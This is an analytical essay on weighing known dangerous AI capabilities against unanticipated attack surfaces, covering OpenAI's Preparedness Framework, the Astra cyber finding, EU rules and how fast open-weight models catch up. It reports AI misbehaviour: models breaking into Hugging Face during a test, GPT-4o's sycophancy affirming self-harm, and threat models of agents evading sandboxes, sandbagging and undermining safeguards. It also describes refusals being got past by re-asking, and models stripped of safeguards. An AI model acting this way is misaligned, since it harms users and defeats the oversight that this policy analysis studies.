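# How AI risk research should weigh unknown attack surfaces against known dangerous capabilities

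## What the choice is between

Research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) studies how AI systems could cause or assist harm on a very large scale, and how people might prevent it. Most of this work tests AI models for a short list of dangerous capabilities, mainly helping with biological and chemical weapons and with cyberattacks, and tries to slow the spread of those capabilities. Critics argue that AI can do harm in far more ways than the list covers, and that researchers should put more effort into finding the others. Money and skilled people are scarce, so funders have to favor one kind of work or decide how to divide resources between the two.

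In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the European Union's AI Act, sought contractors to help it assess the risks of those models, with a budget of €9,080,000. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported that five of the tender's six lots each covered one named risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber offence; loss of control over AI systems; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks. The tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, ties the work to the Commission's powers to evaluate models, demand safeguards from their makers and restrict a model's availability. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, leads the consortium that won the CBRN lot. In its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, it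 promises threat models, benchmarks and assessments of the most advanced models.

A funder with the same sum and no lots to fill could spend it on a better test of whether AI helps people make biological weapons. It could also spend it on a search for harms that nobody tests for, and pay people who know how food distribution or court records work to look for ways an AI system could wreck them. (The European tender does not keep the two entirely apart. "Sociotechnical risks" is a wide label, and the lots include workshops on risk modelling, where new routes to harm may well turn up.)

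The choice matters because later decisions depend on what researchers have measured. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, risk assessments now help determine whether developers can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars. Those decisions cannot take into account a danger that no one has looked for, and they may give too little or too much weight to a known danger that researchers have measured badly. A search for new dangers may also find nothing.

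### The terms

The term "attack surface" comes from computer security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it in its glossary as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. An office network's attack surface includes the login page, the email inbox and the old printer that nobody has updated. Writers on AI risk apply the term well beyond computers. Manheim's *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* counts human bodies, courts and economies as part of the attack surface. In this wider sense, an attack surface is every point at which someone or something can harm a system, a person or a society. It is unanticipated when defenders left it out of their threat models.

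A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, how, and to what target. For example, a criminal gang uses an AI model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, locks the patient records and demands a ransom. Threat models used in practice also describe the gang's skills and the hospital's defences, because the plausibility of the attack depends on them.

Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls a skill a dangerous capability only if it materially weakens some constraint on a credible route to harm. Musheno pictures a gate that an actor must reach before a particular harm becomes feasible, and a ladder built from what the actor already has, such as money, training or a laboratory. AI can add rungs to the ladder by helping a trained chemist troubleshoot an experiment, for example,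 but it can't supply enriched uranium. The same model might therefore make a harm feasible for a well-equipped state programme while a novice remains far from being able to cause it.

Uplift is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to cause harm, compared with the other tools available. Researchers estimate it with an uplift study, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines as a comparison between people who perform a task with an AI system and a baseline, such as people who have the internet but no AI. The baseline matters a great deal because a model that repeats information found in any library may look alarming but provide almost no uplift.

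Spread, or proliferation, happens when a capability that a few people hold becomes available to many. This can occur because costs fall, thieves copy models or safeguards fail. Developers also publish open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Whoever has the parameters can run the model unsupervised, alter it and remove its safeguards. The Singapore Consensus puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones on common benchmarks, depending on the capability. It also reports that scientists broadly expect hacking skill at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to spread and disrupt cybersecurity within months. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that once a model's parameters leak, attackers are in essentially the same position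 as the evaluators who tested it.

### Unmeasured, unlisted, unknown

People call a danger "unknown" when nobody has measured it properly, and also when nobody has thought of it. These need different research.

Biological uplift is a listed danger of uncertain size. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with participants who had only the internet. A 153-person trial in a real laboratory, with models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. The results are compatible because writing a protocol is much easier than carrying one out. But they leave a wide range of possible sizes for the danger, and models have improved since. Another trial could narrow that range.

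Estimates of this sort can be badly wrong. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark on which the model GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common programming error that lets data spill into neighbouring memory. When other researchers put different supporting software around the same model, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts. But everyone involved knew what they were trying to measure and could correct the figure.

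Nobody can correct the estimate of a danger that was never included in the analysis. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the distinction between "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" famous in 2002. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016), in *Unknowns, Black Swans and the risk/uncertainty distinction*, trace the terms to engineering circles in the 1950s and argue that economists have neglected unknown unknowns. They observe that people cannot judge the probability of something they have never imagined. A research funder can ask how likely another biology trial is to change the estimate of uplift, but cannot ask this about a particular harm that nobody has conceived, and so can only try to value the search for unknown harms as a whole.

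A risk that is missing from one analysis may be known to other people. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, divides surprising extreme events, or "black swans", into three kinds: unknown unknowns, events that other people know about but the analysts do not, and events that the analysts listed but dismissed as too improbable to occur. He argues that each kind requires different measures. Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, objected to the breadth of this definition and wanted to keep "black swan" for unknown unknowns, because the wider use can lead to poor risk management. The FAIR Institute, which writes on information risk analysis, uses the word "cluelessness" for cases such as a business suffering an outage because someone left a critical database off the inventory.

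The label matters because it affects who is blamed and what people do next. It is often open to dispute after the event. The Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG) notes that the writer Nassim Taleb portrays the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a black swan, while others call them a predictable surprise.

A danger is unlisted if it is absent from AI risk work, whether or not anyone elsewhere knows of it. Emotional dependence on chatbots seems to have been unlisted for a while, even though people were discussing it publicly. Dai and colleagues (2026), cited in the Singapore Consensus, found that posts on a ChatGPT discussion forum about attachment and dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists first reported on the issue. Researchers may only need to find and listen to someone who already knows of an unlisted danger, but if nobody knows of it, they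 have to explore or build protection that works without knowing what is coming.

### Four cases

To cause harm, an AI needs a capability and an attack surface to use it on, and threat models can omit either. In the table below, a capability or attack surface is "known" if the people who assess and defend against AI risk have included it in their threat models, even if they haven't measured it well.

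| | Attack surface known | Attack surface unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Capability known | A model finds flaws in a power company's software, which defenders already guard. | A model's help with pathogens goes into an attack on a staple crop, when the threat model covers only human infection. |
| Capability unknown | A model trained on genomic data spots a biological threat to people that experts had missed. | Looking back: a chatbot affirms vulnerable users' harmful beliefs, and tests before release do not catch it. |

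Barnett and Thiergart raise the genomic case as a possibility, and nobody has reported it happening in the form they describe. Only a careless assessor would fail to list the crop case. Bengio and colleagues include animals and plants in their definition of a biological weapon, so specialists plainly know that crops could be a target.

The chatbot case is real. The Singapore Consensus recounts that in April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to identify excessive sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them) in its model GPT-4o, which affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. The case fits the cell imperfectly because sycophancy is a tendency more than a capability, there was no attacker, and some users could see what was happening. A better example is hard to find, since any present danger an author could add to the table would no longer be unknown.

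Evaluators on both sides of the debate have reason to test known capabilities against known targets, and nobody can design a specific test for a harm when the capability and the target are both unknown. Much of the dispute is therefore about cases where only one of the two is known, especially a known capability used on an unexpected target.

Suppose evaluators know that a model is good at exploiting software flaws, and its developer has trained it to refuse to use that skill for attacks. If the refusal holds, it protects a target nobody has thought of just as well as one that everybody guards. If the refusal fails, or someone runs an open-weight copy without it, the outcome depends on the target's defences, and people seldom build defences for a target they haven't thought of. One researcher might therefore classify the case as a "known capability" that existing work covers, while another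 classifies it as a neglected "unknown attack surface". The same event can fit both descriptions, as when OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills in July 2026.

Test scores alone will not settle which classification is right. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, warns that capability evaluations do not measure risk directly. Harm in the cyber and CBRN domains also depends on attackers' behaviour and incentives and on targets' defences, which vary widely. Those who want to put known dangers first can read this as a call for better threat models of biological and cyber attack, while those worried about unlisted targets can read it as a reason to study more of society than capability tests cover.

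When the target is known but the capability is not, defenders know what to protect, but evaluators may not know which skill to test for. Barnett and Thiergart think identifying that skill will get harder as models learn from data and by methods unlike anything in human education.

### The positions

Those who would prioritize known dangerous capabilities argue that a few capabilities could cause mass deaths or cripple essential systems, that these are already spreading, and that researchers have some idea how to measure them and slow their spread. They conclude that extra funding for this work would improve safety more than funding a search for unknown attack surfaces, which may find nothing.

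Those who would put unanticipated attack surfaces first reply that defenders working from a list of known dangerous capabilities will prepare only for what its compilers thought of, while attackers and autonomous AI systems can use other routes. They argue that if the routes to harm are as numerous as Manheim believes, the worst one may well be missing from the list, so additional funding should go to searching for routes nobody has examined.

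On a middle view, each kind of work helps the other. A successful search adds a new danger to the list that evaluators can test for, and a capability test that reveals a surprising skill gives searchers somewhere to start. *Forecasting Unknown-Unknowns by Boosting the Risk Radar within the Risk Intelligent Organisation* (Marshall et al., 2018) similarly uses cybersecurity examples to argue that risk managers should concentrate on turning unknown unknowns into known knowns. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates companies' own safety rules, has a separate criterion for open-ended red teaming, in which testers attack a system without a fixed list of harms to check.

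The Singapore Consensus also recommends both, but for somewhat different purposes. Its summary of priorities places uplift studies under biological and chemical security, and fast, broad screening for unknown risks under mental health and consumer protection. These priorities don't settle whether a search for unlisted routes to mass death deserves money that would otherwise pay for another biology trial. Someone who holds the middle view also has to answer that question, because the two kinds of work can compete for the same €9 million even if they help each other.

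## How a danger comes to be tracked, and what the lists leave out

The large AI developers publish which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model turns out to be too capable. OpenAI does this in its Preparedness Framework and Anthropic in its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared such documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Their shared features include a timetable for tests, an intention to bring out a model's full abilities during testing, and conditions for halting development.

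The dangers that such a document covers fully are its tracked categories, and for each one the company has set a capability threshold, tests and safeguards. Staff may worry about other dangers and even study them, but the company has not publicly promised what it will do when a model becomes good at causing them.

### From a field of harm to a safeguard

OpenAI's cybersecurity category is a good example of the process because a model has since reached its top level.

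Someone first has to propose a category of harm. OpenAI (2023) named four in the first version of its framework: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion, and model autonomy, which covers a model's ability to gather resources, copy itself and improve itself. The company described these as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, but acknowledged that it also wanted a fairly compact list for efficiency. Separate categories let it hire specialists and design tests and safeguards for each one.

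The company then writes a threat model. In the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the main cyber concern is the volume of attacks. Attackers face bottlenecks, and a model that removes them could multiply existing kinds of attack until defenders can't keep up. OpenAI added a second route to harm, in which a model that can work alone for long periods gets past the company's own sandboxes and monitoring, weakening OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews and approves the threat models.

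The company derives thresholds from the threat model. A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find and develop working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't know about) in many hardened real-world systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

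Evaluators next need tests that show when a model is near a threshold. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, the company begins with evaluations that it can run often and cheaply as proxies for the real capability. A low score can help rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has, so OpenAI also uses expert testers and slower, more expensive evaluations by outsiders. It treats any single result as a lower bound, since better supporting software may bring out more ability later.

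Each threshold has its own safeguard requirements. For a model at the High cyber level, OpenAI requires stronger security around the model, protection against misuse before outsiders can use it, and protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. The 2025 text lists no safeguards for Critical, but it commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Staff write one report on capabilities and another on safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reviews both and advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision.

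### Astra reaches the Critical level

When the second version appeared, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the Critical threshold for cyber sounded extremely high. A model reached that threshold less than seventeen months later.

On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown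 flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction.

The wording of the threshold mattered here. In 2023, OpenAI had asked for exploits "across all software projects", and in 2025 it reduced this to many hardened critical systems. Its description of Astra follows the later text closely. Under the earlier one, the same findings might not have been enough, at least by that route. (The alternative route, a novel attack from a broad goal, stayed the same.)

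It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. It paused some of the work on Astra in August, and the promise expired once the company had specified a Critical standard. *Path to Astra* addresses that standard in a section on required safeguards. A critic could fairly object that OpenAI wrote the standard only when it had a model that needed one. Still, the category gave the company a definition to test against and a reason to stop work before the model's release, both of which it would have lacked for a danger outside the list.

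### The clause on unknown unknowns

The first version of the framework also covered dangers that nobody had named. The second of its five elements was "seeking out unknown-unknowns", and OpenAI promised to keep identifying and analysing unknown categories of catastrophic risk. It called its list of four risk categories "almost certainly not exhaustive" and expected to add to it. It planned to find candidates by following new research and watching for misuse of its models.

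In April 2025 this element disappeared. OpenAI now began from the belief that only a limited number of AI capabilities could pose new risks of severe harm, and gave five criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks the capability behind it:

1. **Plausible.** Someone can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** Evaluators can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
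3. **Severe.** The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could have caused the harm in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way of stopping it.

Three fields met OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put five more into a new class, Research Categories, for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but did not meet the criteria. These were long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, deliberate underperformance in tests, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI promised to develop threat models and tests for these five, and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. It put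 persuasion in neither class. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported this in the Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework* as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

Stein-Perlman approved of dropping the clause on unknown unknowns, which he thought had never made sense and which OpenAI had ignored. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he called the new framework clearly better than the old one but "totally inadequate", especially on the risk that models themselves misbehave. He also complained that OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

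In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI's new framework applied only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. He thought that a company that defends only against moves it can lay out in detail is bound to fail. OpenAI could still revise its list when it learned of a new danger, but Mowshowitz regarded this as completely different from treating unknown unknowns as a threat before anyone has identified them.

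Mowshowitz's account is rather generous to OpenAI's old text. OpenAI had given each of its four tracked categories a scale from Low to Critical, and it could not release a model that scored too high on any of them. It never gave unknown unknowns a scale, so the rules did not stop a release on those grounds, however serious the danger seemed. When Mowshowitz assessed GPT-4 Turbo, he scored them himself, on a scale where 1 is Low and 4 is Critical. He put unknown unknowns at 2.2, slightly above cybersecurity at 2.1. The number is a sensible way to express unease, but nobody could have run a test to correct it.

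Both critics have a point. The clause bound OpenAI to very little, and an outsider could not have told whether the company was carrying it out. But it publicly committed the company to looking, and OpenAI could have strengthened it by adding a budget, a named team or a yearly report of what the search had found. Instead, OpenAI removed it. The 2025 version still has a "holistic risk assessment", which draws on internal research and outside experts, and a periodic review of the categories.

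### What the word "measurable" rules out

An unknown danger fails the first criterion because there is no causal path to trace, and it fails the second because nobody can design a test for a harm that nobody has conceived. This would be true of any list of tracked capabilities, and it is not a fault in the list as such, because a threshold that no one can test will never trigger a safeguard.

The criteria are more likely to exclude dangers that someone has only just thought of. Suppose that a search of the kind described earlier raises the worry that AI agents might alter court records in so many places that judges and banks can no longer rely on them. The searcher can describe a causal path, but no test exists, and it isn't clear whether a test should measure hacking, forgery or the patience to make thousands of small changes. It would also be hard to show that thousands of people would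 die, or that the damage would be immediate. The danger would therefore fail two or three of the criteria when it most needed study.

Research Categories exist partly for such cases, and they improve on a simple choice between tracking a danger and ignoring it. But all five in the 2025 version are capabilities that AI safety researchers had already discussed at length. OpenAI did not say how it would add a danger that those researchers had not discussed.

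The choice of which dangers to track can also become circular. Companies build good tests for the fields they track, and then they can point to those tests as a reason for tracking them. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, gave a similar reason for leaving out radiological and nuclear risks and risks from autonomous models. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it rejected them because studies of their likelihood were immature and often lacked clear threat models or methods. That may describe the research accurately, but it is a weak reason for expecting no harm. If every developer followed it, few would pay for the studies that could show how likely these harms are.

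### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was doing so because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI's post of the same day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cited Astra and the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

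OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026, so it is still unclear whether a search for unknown dangers will return. In late September, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run (training in which a model improves by trial and feedback). OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify these practices.

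OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* came out in November and is arranged by stages of a model's life: research, use inside the company, and release. An article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the safeguards at each stage. Some are tied to listed dangers, such as the classifiers that block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Others, such as training the model without an internet connection, apply whatever the model is trying to do. The three stages organise safeguards but do not provide a procedure for adding dangers to the tracked list.

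Two other announcements come closer to the old clause. In November, OpenAI agreed to give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire deep access to its models and systems, partly so that these outside organisations could "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The four study how models behave and how strong their safeguards are, so they are better placed to find an unexpected fault in a model than an unexpected target in society.

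On 30 November, OpenAI also called for leading developers to adopt thresholds on general capability. The Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна, in *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, reported that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI would first ask them to prove that they can monitor the model well enough. It suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests, and described it as the closest thing to a model's IQ. Such a threshold would apply before anyone had named a harm. But it would show only that the model had become more capable, and the developer would still have to work out what to protect.

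### What European law asks for

The European Union has kept an open-ended duty like the one OpenAI dropped. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, released in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, and regulators presume that a company that follows it is obeying the law. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of the most advanced models must always assess four specified risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also identify other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

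The Code gives some guidance on how to look for risks. Developers must consider sources of risk beyond what a model can do, including its tendencies (such as making things up) and the conditions of its use (such as how much human oversight it has). They must write scenarios describing how each risk could lead to harm. They can draw evidence from incident databases and interviews with experts and laypeople. A company that took this guidance seriously might well have heard about emotional dependence on chatbots from its own users.

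A risk found in this way enters much the same process as the four specified ones. Developers must compare it with risk tiers they defined in advance, which CSET notes must be measurable and based on model capabilities. The difficulty with measurement therefore returns, but by then the danger has a name and someone responsible for it. Outsiders will find it hard to check how thoroughly companies search for such risks, because the Code requires companies to publish only summaries of their documents, and only under limited conditions.

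OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the European rules and a Californian law on frontier AI, though OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The company says that it has structured processes for identifying systemic risks and that, based on its analysis, it currently addresses four categories, the same four that the Code specifies. A reader cannot tell whether the analysis found nothing else serious enough or OpenAI stopped at the required minimum.

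The definition of risk in that document is also limited to "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm, including a model's contribution to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. These thresholds are far lower than the Preparedness Framework's, by a factor of at least twenty for deaths and a hundred for economic damage, so the definition covers many more of the dangers people already know about. But the word "foreseeable" excludes any danger that nobody could have foreseen, and it gives a company some room to argue that dangers it merely failed to foresee were unforeseeable.

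### How the companies compare

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, scores the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from the practices of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. The criteria are grouped into four equally weighted dimensions. One of these, risk identification, covers classifying known risks, identifying unknown ones, and modelling how risks turn into harm, so the search for unknown risks counts for only part of a quarter of the total.

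Nearly all of the twelve companies scored 0% on identifying unknown risks, and none scored above 10%. Amazon and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks". No company described a process for discovering new categories of danger. No company firmly committed to using red-teaming findings to update its threat models, which is how a chance discovery would become a tracked danger.

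The scores for known risks are better, if uneven.

| Company | Overall score | Risk identification |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% |

OpenAI led on risk identification largely because of its coverage of known dangers, which SaferAI scored at 63%. SaferAI credited it for dividing autonomy into several separate risks. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four domains SaferAI looked for: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. It also examines whether models reason strategically to pursue their own ends. But much of its framework is discretionary, with wording to the effect that the company may update something if it sees a need.

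Anthropic came first overall, and was one of only three companies to score above 10% for explaining why it left some risks out. SaferAI rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026, too late to be assessed, so the 0–10% range may not describe its current policy.

These ratings measure written commitments, a limit that SaferAI's researchers acknowledge, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in research from 2022, but SaferAI gave the company no credit for this because the work was outside its framework and might have ended. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. These caveats make little difference to the result for unknown risks, where almost all the scores are zero. But the result is evidence of what companies have committed to, and only weak evidence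 of what their researchers do.

### Known dangers that nobody tracks

Persuasion was a well-known danger when OpenAI removed it from its list. The company, as quoted by Mowshowitz, explained that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion does not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. It said it would continue to forbid political manipulation in its usage rules, study its models' persuasive abilities and investigate misuse. Mowshowitz guessed that persuasion had not met the requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He argued that this requirement misjudges the danger, because people persuaded by a machine may no longer want to undo the harm. OpenAI's old Critical level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and public awareness campaigns would probably do little against such a model.

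Andrew Maynard, who writes on technology and risk, calls such cases orphan risks. In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026), he compared safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He identified four filters that determine which risks a company keeps on its own list. A risk is more likely to stay if the company can measure it, the harm is severe enough, others can audit the company's response, and addressing it does not put the company at too great a disadvantage against competitors.

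Maynard found that companies often describe the risks missing from their own lists well when the law requires it. He uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the dangers a company selects for itself and those that regulators select for it. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025 and brought much of it back in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation", in the document it wrote for regulators. The law had changed in between, but Maynard saw little sign that the danger had suddenly grown.

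The comparison of documents supports this well, since they are dated and anyone can read them. The filter of competitive cost is more of an inference, because companies do not write that they dropped a risk for being expensive. (Maynard developed the paper from a draft by Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and then spent three days rewriting it himself. Readers may want to bear this in mind, as Anthropic is one of the four companies he examines.)

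Manipulation is now on a list required by law, but so far this has only partly restored it as a tracked danger. OpenAI has set three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That could be right for influence campaigns, which leave traces across many accounts. But under this approach, no test result for manipulation would stop a release the way a Critical finding in cyber can.

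Companies overlook other known dangers that fall within a category they do track. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay for TIME, Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson argue that work on AI and weapons focuses too much on the "lone wolf virus terrorist". States and terrorist groups get much less attention, as do chemical weapons, improvised explosives and biological agents that do not spread from person to person. Making and using sarin, a nerve agent, involves different technical steps from making a virus, so a model's virology score may be a poor measure of how much it would help with sarin. Hersman and Nelson want separate tests for each.

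OpenAI's framework supports part of the complaint. OpenAI puts chemical and biological weapons in one category, but states in a footnote that it will prioritise biological evaluations and use them as indicators for the whole category, because biological threats could be more severe. The High threshold refers to help for novices, and explosives are not among the tracked or research categories. However, Hersman and Nelson do not count tests or compare budgets, so their essay is better evidence that these gaps exist than of how much attention each danger gets.

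A defender of the present lists would say that leaving out smaller threats is part of setting priorities, since a pandemic could kill millions, far more than a bomb made with a chatbot's help. Hersman and Nelson reply that the smaller threats are more probable and could still kill many people. They add that someone who uses AI to explore a chemical or explosive attack may be rehearsing for a biological one later. If so, a company that watches only for the worst case will miss some early signs of it.

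Hersman and Nelson also explain why companies may struggle to correct the lists by themselves. Governments hold classified intelligence about what states and armed groups are trying to do, while AI companies know what their models can do and which users are behaving suspiciously. Each side may therefore miss a danger that the other's information would make obvious. They propose partnerships in which people with security clearance can examine both kinds of evidence together.

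## The case for putting known dangerous capabilities first

The companies' lists may be incomplete, but a dangerous capability on them seldom stays with the company that first achieved it. That company usually keeps its model closed, so it can monitor its customers and cut off those who misuse it. Models with the same capability then become cheaper to run. Within a year or so, another developer releases an open-weight model that matches the older closed one, and some people who download it remove its safeguards. Those who would put known capabilities first want scarce money spent on slowing this spread and preparing for these capabilities to be widely available without safeguards.

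### How fast capabilities spread

Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, measures the gap between open-weight and closed models with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The difference in score was about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) added that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

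In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on hacking alone. Two Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models 4 to 7 months older. On 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a somewhat longer lag for a newer model, GLM-5.3.

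| Source | Field | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | Best models up to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability | Best models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3, 2026 | 6–7 months |

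The tests differ, so it is hard to tell from these figures whether the gap is closing. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, points out that such comparisons run every model in a simple standard set-up rather than in the software its developer trained it to use. Measuring the lag in months can also understate the difference. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but that it was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Even so, every estimate of the lag in the table is under a year.

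Prices fall too. AISI calculated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far through the attack. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents on short tasks that both models always solved.

V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI's testers got past its refusals by asking again a few times. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper says that retraining an open model to remove its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars at most. He also says that a keyword search on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, turns up about 15,000 models that other users have already altered so that they should no longer refuse harmful requests.

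The lag gives defenders time to prepare. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If a lag of 4 to 7 months held for them, open models of the same strength would appear between August and November 2026. AISI did not make this forecast, and it warned that its figures cannot predict whether open models will reproduce those jumps. Casper, however, thought an open model might match the hacking skills of two later closed models, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, by around Christmas.

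Defenders cannot use all of that time. They have to get access to the closed model, find the flaws in their own systems, write fixes and persuade everyone to install them. The fixes can also help attackers, as Epoch AI reported in late October. Its researchers gave GLM-5.3 a set of security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click.

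Slowing the spread also hinders defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that they first tried commercial models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. They finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, who opposes publishing models with dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

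The episode is good evidence that defenders need a capable model that will not refuse them in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for publishing every model's parameters, because developers could instead meet that need by giving vetted defenders special access.

### A simulated network and a real laboratory

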